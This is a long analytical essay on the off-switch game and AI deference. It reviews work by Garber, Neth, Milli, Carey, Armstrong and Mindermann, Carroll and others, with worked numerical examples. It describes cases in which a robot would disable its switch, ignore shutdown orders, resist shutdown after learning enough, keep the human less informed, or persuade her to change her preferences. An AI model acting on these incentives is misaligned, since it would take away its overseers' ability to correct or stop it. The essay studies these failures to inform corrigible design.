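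Before the robot inspects the code, the human's choice meets the evidence condition, since "off" goes with an average payoff of −1 and "on" with an average of 2. Once the robot sees legacy code, both inequalities fail, because the human will say "off" if the code is worth 3 and "on" if it is worth −1. The robot could work out the exact payoff from her answer, but its best response would be to do the opposite of what she said. Her reasoning is correct for an average over two kinds of code, but the robot knows which kind it has. The averages in the evidence condition must therefore take into account everything the robot knows.

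The original theorem holds in a more general form. If the robot's observation contains no information about the state beyond what the human's provides, always deferring is optimal, even if neither knows the full state. If the human's observation adds nothing to the robot's, the robot never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a second file-deletion example, which has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two types of code. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask, and the expected payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, the robot should ask about only one type of code, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra information, they can run the code in a better set of cases, but only if the robot sometimes acts without asking. Deferring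 also gives the human information. In the first example, a human who knows the robot's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

### When the human and the robot can talk

One remedy is to let the robot tell the human what it knows. Garber and colleagues add one round of messages that carry no penalty before anyone acts. If the robot has enough different messages to report everything it observes, always deferring is optimal. In the first file-deletion game, it could tell her which code it has. She would then approve exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an expected payoff of 2. If the human can report everything she observes, the robot can make every decision itself without lowering the expected payoff.

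A larger set of possible messages never lowers the best expected payoff, but its effect on deference is harder to predict. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, letting the human send a single bit of information raises the share of cases in which the robot should defer from one fifth to two fifths, because the robot can use her message to work out which of the remaining questions are worth asking.

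They also argue that letting the robot say more can make it defer less. In their example, the robot has three possible observations, two of which can be arbitrarily rare. It should always defer when it has either no messages available or three. With two, according to the paper, it should use them to report the rare observations and act directly on the common one, so it rarely defers. The payoffs as printed don't quite establish this, because the robot could do equally well by always deferring and using one message for both the common observation and a rare one. Slightly raising one of the payoffs breaks the tie in favour of deferring less, so the conclusion stands.

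All these results assume the human understands the robot's policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what she could infer from being asked, and find that giving her more information can then lower the payoff. In their example it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because she sees more detail and so refuses an action the robot knows is good. A robot that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed, even though its objective is to benefit her.

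In these examples, the robot avoids shutdown only to raise a payoff it shares with the human, so avoiding shutdown is good for her by the model's measure. Garber and colleagues reply that this payoff may be only the function that best approximates what she acts to maximise. If it leaves out something she cares about, a policy that is optimal in the game can still be bad for her.

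## Learning from the human and being bound by the human

A robot can learn the human's decision without having to obey it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about free information, but the comparison covers only the learning. I. J. Good published the best-known version of the result in 1967, which says that someone who can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. A robot that defers gives up more than someone who only looks at evidence, because it must also accept whatever the human decides.

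### Good's theorem

In the version Neth presents, an agent has probabilities over a finite set of states and must choose from a finite set of options. Each option has a known utility in each state. Before choosing, the agent can learn which of several answers is true. Exactly one answer is true in each state, and every answer has a nonzero probability.

The theorem needs three further assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility. It is certain that it will conditionalise, which means replacing each of its probabilities with the probability given the answer. And learning is free, so it changes neither the available options nor their utilities. Then

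Σ P(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum runs over the possible answers e, and each maximum is over the options f. The left side is the expected value of learning first and choosing afterwards, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

To prove it, take the option that is best now. Its current expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. After any answer, the agent can still choose this option, so the agent's best choice then is at least as good. Averaging over the answers gives the inequality. The agent gains only if at least one answer would make it prefer a different option.

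The assumption that learning is free can fail even if the human answers at once. Neth mentions that Rob, his version of the hotel-booking robot, might change Alice's preferences by making a proposal, and might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

### Hearing "off" and acting anyway

The proof of Good's theorem depends on the agent's freedom to keep its original choice. As Neth points out, a robot that defers loses this freedom, because it cannot carry out the action after the human says "off".

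In the off-switch game, the loss is easy to calculate. A robot that hears the answer and then chooses freely receives the larger of E[U | on] and zero after "on", and the larger of E[U | off] and zero after "off". A robot that defers receives E[U | on] after "on" and zero after "off". The value of learning minus the value of deferring is therefore

P(on) × max{−E[U | on], 0} + P(off) × max{E[U | off], 0}

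This is zero exactly when the evidence condition holds. The condition therefore also means that the robot would follow the human's answer even if it were free to ignore it.

Deferring and learning have different values in Neth's example of a confident robot. With an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68, but learning is worth 40, because the robot would book regardless of what it heard. The robot satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and is willing to listen, but Neth finds little comfort in that willingness because the robot would ignore a refusal.

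The gap also matters when the human is rational. Suppose the robot has a fourth option: to disable the switch but watch whether she reaches for it. This is worth as much as learning, so it is never worse than deferring. In Russell's hotel example, with a rational Harriet, this option and deferring are both worth 18. The second part of the off-switch theorem, that deferring is the only best move, therefore depends on the game having no such option. If the option exists and the human is rational, the robot is indifferent between obeying her switch and imitating obedience, so even a small loss or gain in payoff from disabling the switch would decide which it prefers.

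### Robots that refuse information

Good's theorem fails for some agents that do not maximise expected utility, and Neth argues that designers might have reasons to build such agents. One kind follows the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory and can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. These agents sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them.

A small example shows how this can stop a robot from deferring. Suppose that an action is worth either 10 or −10, with equal probability, and that the human judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. The average payoff is 6 after "on" and −6 after "off", so the evidence condition holds, and an expected-utility maximiser values deferring at 3. A risk-weighted robot starts from the worst possible payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much.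 Let the function be the square of the probability. If the robot defers, it has a 10 per cent chance of −10, a 50 per cent chance of zero and a 40 per cent chance of 10, which it values at

−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

Switching itself off is worth zero, so the robot does that instead of asking the human. But if it had already heard "on", it would value the action at −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8 and go ahead. It prefers not to ask because it knows it would act on the answer.

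Agents with imprecise beliefs can also refuse information. Such an agent holds a set of probabilities for an event rather than a single estimate. One cautious rule is to judge each plan by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth −10, and the robot knows only that the human is right between 45 and 95 per cent of the time. Acting directly is worth 2. If she is right with probability a, following her answer is worth 10a − 4, which could be as low as 0.5. The cautious robot therefore acts without asking, although deferring would be worth 3 if a were 70 per cent, the middle of the range. Listening before choosing would not help, because the robot's rule would then lead it to follow her answer.

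One reply is that designers should not build agents like these. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and might want AI agents to share that sensitivity.

However, both examples assume that the human might be wrong. Deferring to a rational human gives the robot the larger of U and zero, whatever U turns out to be, which is at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case. A robot will therefore prefer to defer as long as it prefers options that are never worse and sometimes better, even if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Its attitudes to risk and ambiguity can give it a reason not to defer only if the human might make mistakes.

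Neth's other argument concerns an agent that doubts whether it will update correctly. Conditionalising, even approximately, is computationally intractable in general, so a real system will sometimes get it wrong. An advanced agent would presumably know this about itself. Neth has shown elsewhere that any positive probability of failing to conditionalise makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

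Suppose Harriet is rational and her answer is clear, but the confident robot has a probability δ of drawing exactly the wrong conclusion from it. Listening and then choosing is then worth 40.5 − 41δ, so the robot should refuse to listen if δ exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the same limit as for a noisy channel. This argument against learning doesn't apply to a switch that works automatically. If Harriet's refusal stops the booking without passing through the robot's reasoning, deferring is still worth 40.5. Neth accepts that misleading signals threaten deference when the human's answer takes effect automatically, while aversion to information threatens it when the robot processes the answer and then decides.

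### When the robot can learn elsewhere

Because the evidence condition depends on everything the robot already knows, the human's answer helps only if it adds to that knowledge. As the robot's evidence improves, it can tolerate less human error. In Neth's example, the hotel had a 10 per cent chance of being bad, and the limit was about 1.2 per cent. If further evidence cuts that chance to 1 per cent but leaves the average loss at 5 and the average gain at 45, the earlier tolerance formula gives a limit of 0.05 / (0.05 + 44.55), or about 0.11 per cent. Harriet may be just as good a judge as before, but she now has to be right almost 999 times in 1,000.

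Good's theorem explains why this happens on average. For a robot facing a rational human, the expected value of deferring is the average of the larger of U and zero, and evidence from elsewhere doesn't change it on average. But evidence can raise the expected value of the robot's best unaided choice, and never lowers it. The average incentive to defer can therefore only stay the same or shrink as the robot learns. In Russell's hotel example, the incentive starts at 8. Suppose Robbie can find out from Harriet's old bookings whether the hotel's value to her is above or below 10. If it is above 10, he gains nothing by asking. If it is below, his belief is uniform between −40 and 10, and asking is worth 1. The two cases are equally likely, so his average incentive to defer falls from 8 to 0.5.

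Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this problem at the end of their paper. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the payoff. They warn that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Robbie's search through the old bookings is worth 17.5 on its own. Deferring to Harriet is worth 18 − 26ε if she errs with the same probability ε whatever the stakes. If Robbie can do only one, he should defer only if she is wrong less than about 1.9 per cent of the time.

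Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, extended this worry into a problem they call fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. An AI that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to let people stop it, because they know something about that objective. But it has a stronger reason to stay on, learn what they know by watching them, and pursue the objective itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It can average over any uncertainty that no observation could remove and act as though its objective were fixed. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

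Making human behaviour less informative to the AI to prevent this could also weaken the AI's reason to defer, since it defers only because that behaviour is informative. The AI can learn from the human's choices until it no longer needs her if they are strong evidence about the payoff, but if they are weak evidence, the evidence condition may fail from the start.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the AI ends up believing. An AI that considers the right objective possible, and learns correctly, might stop deferring only when it no longer needs correction. The danger is an AI that doesn't consider the right objective possible. Astral Codex Ten imagines one that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. This AI has a reason to study people's tastes in colour but no reason to let them stop it, because every objective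 it considers possible calls for paperclips. *The Veto Variable* describes the limiting case, in which a robot is certain of its goal and sees no corrective value in a human override.

One reply is that the human will always know things the robot does not, such as whether her trip is cancelled, so her choice remains evidence about the payoff even if the robot fully knows her tastes.

The reply is correct, but the incentive it preserves may be very small. Suppose Robbie knows exactly what Harriet likes, but not whether her trip is still on. The hotel is worth 45 to her if the trip is on and −5 if it isn't, and he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has been cancelled. His incentive to defer is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 if she makes no mistakes, and it disappears once she errs more than about 0.11 per cent of the time. If he could look up the cancellation himself, he would not need her answer.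 Harriet's private information therefore gives Robbie a reason to leave the switch alone only if he can't get it himself, it concerns something that matters enough, and it reliably affects what she chooses.

### Robots that can refuse an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from the human but is never bound by her. In each round, she orders an action and the robot chooses whether to comply. She knows how much she values each feature of an action, and the robot has to infer this from her orders. The paper measures obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it expects from choosing for itself instead of obeying. With only two options, this advantage is the gap between learning and deferring calculated above.

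The robot's best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. This never does worse on average than blind obedience, because a robot that can choose freely can also choose to obey. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best policy is blind obedience if and only if the human is rational.

Milli and colleagues' proof concerns a robot that receives orders indefinitely, so it doesn't conflict with the example of the frugal Harriet, whom Robbie should obey although she refuses some good hotels. Robbie can't tell from one answer which of Harriet's refusals are mistakes, but after enough answers he knows her preferences and can overrule her whenever she acts against them. As the number of orders grows, the proportion the robot obeys falls towards the proportion that are best for the human. If she makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more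 from autonomy, but the gain takes longer to reach because her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences.

All of this assumes that the robot's model of the human is right. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it is wrong, using simulations with ten available actions and ten features that mattered to the human. The robot used maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that would make her past orders most probable. When its model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still got a higher payoff than a blindly obedient robot. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, because it treated orders that reflected those features as mistakes, and it could get a lower payoff than it would have by obeying every order.

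In an extreme case, none of the preferences that the robot considers possible would explain an order, so the robot will never follow it. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 respectively on both features. The third action is best if the combined value of the features is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action, which resembles doing nothing, is never the unique best choice, so a robot with this model would have no reason to obey an order to do nothing.

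Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action if it had heard no other order. With the right features, it nearly always would. If the orders fail this test too often, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original one when features were missing and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

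Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such tests can share the faults they are meant to detect. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind assistance games.) Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. If the human keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown orders.

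Carey's main example is a programming error. A parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, determines the human's reward. A risky action gives her 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe one always gives her 1. In 90 per cent of cases the robot has this reward function, but in 10 per cent a sign error gives it 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of her orders. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy of hers can make the expected value positive.

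Adding a shutdown button does not help if the faulty robot can choose whether to shut down. The robot starts with the right probabilities for θ, but because its reward function is wrong, it misreads the human's orders and does not learn the true value. No value of θ would make it prefer shutdown, so it never treats an "off" order as evidence against its plan. If designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She receives 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9.

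Even this works only if the robot cannot avoid the state in which the button operates, because a faulty robot that can avoid it will. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robot shut down too, which makes that robot useless. A shutdown reward exactly equal to the payoff the robot would have expected from staying on helps if avoiding the button slightly lowers its payoff, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

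Carey chose the probabilities and losses to make the problem visible, so they are not estimates of how common such errors would be. But the example shows that the evidence condition concerns the robot's own calculation. The human can be an excellent judge of what is good for her and still have no influence on a robot that calculates it incorrectly. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module, even if its own reward function or beliefs are wrong. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described within the assistance-game framework but does not construct one.

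### Trusting someone with one decision or with all of them

The off-switch game asks the robot to accept the human's judgement about a single choice. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when someone should prefer to hand over every decision to an expert, who would make it using her own probabilities but the other person's utilities. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. Their answer is a condition called total trust. Robbie totally trusts Harriet if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

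E[X | Harriet's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where the outer average is Robbie's. If he learns that her estimate is at least t, his own must be at least t too. Applying the condition to −X gives the mirror image: if her estimate is at most t, so is his.

For a finite set of possible states, Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to preferring the expert's decision in every possible choice. One half of the proof is simple. If total trust fails for some X and t, Robbie expects X to be worth less than t on average when Harriet's estimate of it is at least t. Given a choice between X and a fixed payment just under t, Harriet would take X in exactly the cases where Robbie expects more from the payment, so he would rather not let her choose. Dorst and colleagues also show that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's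 own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

The evidence condition is much weaker. If Harriet approves an action whenever she estimates its payoff at zero or more, the condition requires trusting her estimate of only one quantity, U, at only one threshold, zero. A person can pass this test and fail at other thresholds. Suppose the frugal Harriet refuses hotels worth less than 20 because she underestimates every hotel by 20. As before, deferring to her is worth 16, against 10 for booking without asking. Now suppose she will lose 30 if Robbie doesn't book, because her employer charges her for missing a reservation deadline. With the same bias, she refuses hotels worth less than −10. These are worth −25 on average, which is better than losing 30. Deferring is now worth 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 30 = 8.5, less than the 10 from booking without asking, so Robbie shouldn't defer.

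A designer who wants one robot to defer across many decisions therefore needs more from the human than the off-switch theorem requires. Total trust would be enough if the robot's only alternative were to decide on its present beliefs, but it is not always enough if the robot can listen to the human first. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which Robbie thinks two possibilities, A and B, are equally likely. If A is true, the expert gives A a probability of 90 per cent, and if B is true, she gives B 80 per cent. Robbie totally trusts her, although she isn't certain of her own expertise.

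Now suppose a bet pays 1 if A is true and loses 19 if B is true. The expert always declines it, because even at 90 per cent its expected value is −1. But if Robbie hears her say 90 per cent, he knows that A is true and should accept. Listening before he chooses is worth 0.5 to him, while handing her the decision is worth nothing. Being bound by her choice would never leave him worse off, whatever the decision, only if he adopted exactly the expert's probabilities on learning them. Philosophers call this requirement Reflection. Dorst and colleagues explain that it cannot hold for an expert who might doubt her own expertise, because once Robbie supposes that she is the expert, he is certain of something that she is not.

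## What goes wrong when the human's utility is ill-defined

It makes sense to trust someone's estimate of a quantity only if that quantity exists. The off-switch theorem assumes that a single number, U, measures how good the action is for the human, and that U has its value whether or not the robot asks her. Her utility is ill-defined if no single number measures this, or if nothing determines which number is right.

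The theorem's arithmetic still works in such cases, because it concerns only the robot's belief. Suppose Harriet has no settled view about hotels, but Robbie's designers tell him that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her and that she will refuse exactly when its value is negative. From this, he still correctly calculates that Δ is 8. But his designers have no reason to expect that a booking Harriet refuses would be bad for her.

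Harriet's utility could be ill-defined because her behaviour fits several payoffs equally well, because her preferences change, or because she has no preference until someone asks her. Each possibility undermines a different step of the argument.

### Behaviour that fits opposite payoffs

To infer what someone wants from what she does, a robot has to assume something about how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner turns a reward function, which scores each possible action, into behaviour, including mistakes. They suppose the robot already knows what a person would do in every situation, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that behaviour. Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because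 a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. One is that she cares about nothing and just behaves as she does, another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and a third is that she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that reverses both the reward and the planner. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation has a very short program, but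 they would first have to know which explanation that was.

The same action can be rational under two opposite payoffs. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. This makes sense if she wants to win money, because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confident play as a sign that he has them. In this hand, the two payoffs are exact opposites. Observers could normally tell which one she is pursuing by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they already assume a great deal about how people pursue their goals.

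The same ambiguity can be built into the hotel example. Let x be a score for the hotel that Harriet can see and Robbie cannot, and let his belief about x be uniform between −40 and 60. Harriet refuses when x is negative. Robbie gives a weight of q to the explanation that the payoff is x and she is rational. He gives the remaining weight to the mirror image, in which the payoff is −x and she always picks the worse option. Then

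E[U | off] = q·E[x | x < 0] + (1 − q)·E[−x | x < 0] = (2q − 1)·E[x | x < 0]

The average of x when she refuses is −20, so E[U | off] is −20(2q − 1). Similarly, E[U | on] is 30(2q − 1).

| q | E[U given "off"] | E[U given "on"] | Acting directly | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 30 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.9 | −16 | 24 | 8 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | −4 | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
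| 0.3 | 8 | −12 | −4 | −7.2 | −7.2 |

A refusal counts against the booking if q is above one half and in favour of it if q is below one half. Nothing Harriet does can change q, because both explanations predict the same choice for every hotel. Wängberg and colleagues' model also includes a person with reversed utility, but in that model the robot is unsure how the person will behave. Here Robbie knows exactly how Harriet will behave and is unsure only what her behaviour implies about her good. Whether he concludes from a refusal that the payoff is probably negative therefore depends entirely on the value of q that his designers chose.

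Any sensible designer would set q close to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object, since their point is that this is a "normative assumption", which observation alone cannot justify. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about which choices are mistakes, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements of rationality varied between cultures, between people, and even for the same person after hearing an argument.

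Disagreements of this kind matter more in practice than complete reversals. Suppose that Harriet refuses every hotel with a score below 50. Her choices fit two readings. The score may be what the hotel is really worth to her, and she is much too frugal. Or she may care so much about saving money that the hotel is worth 50 less than its score, and she makes no mistakes. On the first reading, deferring is worth 5.5 and booking without asking is worth 10, so Robbie should overrule her. On the second, deferring is worth 0.5 and booking without asking loses 40. Robbie should defer if he gives the second reading a probability of at least 10 per cent, because wrongly overruling her would leave her 40.5 worse off, while wrongly obeying her would leave her only 4.5 worse off. So doubt about what her behaviour means can also strengthen the case for deferring, if overruling her would do enough harm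 on one of the readings.

### Preferences that change

Even if Harriet's choices always reveal what she wants at the time, she may want something else later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies people whose preferences can change, partly because of an AI system's actions. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, even if it happens after he has changed, but 100 by his new ones. The paper calls a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every standard the person might come to hold.

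Extending the example shows that an off switch does not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the system has shown Bob a sample of a new feed and now asks whether to continue. The feed is equally likely to be strong or mild, and the system can't tell which. A strong sample converts Bob, so he says "on", while a mild one leaves his preferences unchanged, so he says "off". By his original preferences, continuing is worth −100 if the feed is strong and −10 if it is mild. Once converted, he would value it at 100.

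Whether Bob's "on" is evidence for or against the action depends on whether the payoff is defined by his later or his earlier preferences. If it is defined by what he wants when he answers, "on" indicates a payoff of 100 and "off" a payoff of −10. The evidence condition holds, and Δ is 50 − 45 = 5. If it is defined by what he originally wanted, "on" lowers the system's estimate from −55 to −100. Deferring is then worth −50, so the system should switch itself off instead of asking.

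The step that fails here is the comparison between deferring and acting directly. The proof uses the same U for both, so when the human would say "on", the two payoffs cancel out. If asking changes her, they may not. Let U be the action's value to her if the robot doesn't ask, and U′ its value to her once it has asked. If each option is judged by the preferences she has at the time, then deferring minus acting directly is

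−P(off)·E[U | off] + P(on)·E[U′ − U | on]

The first term is the familiar gain from letting her block bad actions. The second is a gain from having changed her mind.

For example, suppose Robbie can word his proposal so persuasively that every hotel becomes worth 20 more to Harriet. His belief about the hotel's original value is again uniform between −40 and 60. She now accepts any hotel originally worth −20 or more, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she accepts, and she values the hotels she accepts at 40 on average. Asking is therefore worth 32 by her new preferences, which is 22 more than booking without asking was worth by her old ones. Only 6 of that gain comes from her refusing hotels, and the other 16 comes from persuasion.

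| Robbie's move | Value by Harriet's original preferences | Value by her preferences after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Switch himself off | 0 | 0 |
| Book without asking | 10 | 30 |
| Ask neutrally | 18 | 30 |
| Ask persuasively | 16 | 32 |

A robot that counts whatever she wants at the time values asking neutrally at 18 and asking persuasively at 32, so it has a strong reason to persuade her. By her original preferences, persuasion leaves her 2 worse off. If persuasion added 40 or more to the value she places on every hotel, she would never refuse, and by her original preferences asking would be worth only 10, the same as not asking. Robbie would still be deferring to her in the theorem's sense, but her switch would no longer protect her.

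Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules designers could use to choose which of a person's preferences count, and find problems with all of them. A system that serves the person's current preferences at each moment will convert Bob if it expects to interact with him for more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. One that serves his final preferences has even more reason to convert him. One that serves his initial preferences won't convert him, but it will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and the system keeps him writing after he has come to hate it.

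The most cautious of the eight rules allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every preference the person might come to have. From the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other passing policy beats under some preferences without doing worse under others. In Bob's case, this leaves only doing nothing. In the hotel table, it rules out both switching off and booking without asking, but it doesn't choose between the two ways of asking.

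A designer might instead give the robot a belief about which preferences count, but even a small probability that the new ones count may make changing someone worthwhile. Rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's model lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 0.6. The robot could instead make her want something easy to provide, which would be worth 1 by her new preferences and 0.59 by her old ones. If the robot assigns a 5 per cent probability to the new preferences being the ones that count, changing her is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.6105, slightly more than the 0.6 for leaving her alone.

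Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. They also point out that the mathematics cannot settle which preferences count. If the story about Bob were about something worthwhile instead of conspiracy theories, the influence could seem desirable even though all the numbers were the same.

### Preferences made in the asking

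Bob at least has a preference at each moment. According to a large body of psychological research, people often form a preference only when asked for one. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, one who calls pitches as he sees them, one who calls them as they are, and one who says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly supports the third umpire's view when applied to preferences.

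Slovic's main evidence is preference reversal. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose, they picked the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name selling prices, 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

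Suppose one of these gamblers holds the safer bet, and a robot proposes to swap it for the riskier one. If the robot asks him to choose, he says "off", but if it infers his answer from the prices he sets, it concludes "on". It isn't obvious that either method reveals his real preference. Slovic notes that calling the riskier bet "overpriced" doesn't imply that the choice was right and the price wrong.

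The wording of a question can even affect whether someone sees an experience as good or bad. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tested this with students who had just heard their professor read Walt Whitman's poetry for a minute. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit were asked whether they would attend a full reading if someone paid them that many dollars. Those with an even digit were asked whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so the students could see that the assignment was arbitrary. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those asked about paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those asked about being paid.

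If those percentages are right for the whole class, at least 40 per cent of the students would have attended for free after one question but not after the other. If a robot proposed signing these students up, their responses would teach it more about the effect of its wording than about what they wanted. The experiment had only 81 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Ariely and colleagues found a similar difference, 8 versus 35 per cent, in another group of 146 students.

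The students' answers weren't random, since in a further experiment they named larger sums for longer readings, whether they were paying to attend or being paid. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had reported that people's valuations can depend on an arbitrary starting point and still respond sensibly to differences in quality or quantity. This is awkward for the off-switch game, because a shutdown choice depends on whether the action is better or worse than nothing. In the poetry experiments, whether students treated a reading as better or worse than nothing depended on the question they were asked.

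Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and co-authors (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they reached a decision, but that these shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A person who refuses an action now might therefore no longer object to it by the time it would have taken effect.

In these cases, the payoff from acting directly has no definite value. The derivation of the evidence condition splits that payoff into two parts, according to whether Harriet would have said "on" or "off". If her preference forms only when Robbie asks, and depends on how Robbie asks, there may be no fact about what she would have said. Robbie can still hold a belief about it, but no discovery about Harriet would show the belief to be right or wrong.

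These findings don't apply to every choice. Ariely and colleagues deliberately picked an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. A person can tell that a robot shouldn't burn down her house without being prompted by a question. But they argue that major decisions, such as whom to marry or which job to take, may be even more open to arbitrary influence than a poetry reading because they combine so many different experiences. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same choice repeatedly, received feedback and were penalized heavily for inconsistency. None of these conditions hold when a person decides once whether to stop an unfamiliar action.

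### How little structure is enough

If the human never makes a mistake, the theorem requires her utility to specify only whether the action is better or worse than being off in each case. A designer could multiply the payoff in each case by a different positive number, making one good hotel worth 1 and another worth 1,000, and deferring would still be best. The size of Δ would change, so the robot could no longer compare it with the burden of interrupting her, but Δ would never become negative.

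This helps if it is clear whether the action is good or bad but not how good or bad. It doesn't help with the mirror-image explanation, Bob or the poetry reading, because in each of them the sign of the utility is in doubt.

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, it also matters how much better or worse one outcome is than another. In Neth's example with a 2 per cent error rate, the robot should book without asking. Suppose instead that only better and worse are well-defined, and the designer counts every good hotel as 1 and every bad one as −1. Booking without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and asking is worth 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.88, so the robot should ask. About 84 per cent of refusals are correct, which is enough to justify asking if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if wrongly refusing a good hotel is nine times as bad as wrongly approving a bad one.

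Ignoring magnitudes doesn't always favour deference. Suppose an action has a 97 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 3 per cent chance of losing 20, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time regardless of the stakes.

| Example | Payoff | Acting directly | Deferring | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neth's hotel, 2% errors | Measured | 40.00 | 39.68 | Act |
| Neth's hotel, 2% errors | +1 or −1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Defer |
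| Rare large loss, 5% errors | Measured | 0.37 | 0.89 | Defer |
| Rare large loss, 5% errors | +1 or −1 | 0.94 | 0.92 | Act |

In the second example, a robot that only counts good and bad outcomes bypasses the human when she is most useful, because it treats a large loss like a small one. Counting this way assumes that every gain and every loss is the same size, so it isn't a neutral way to avoid measuring utility.

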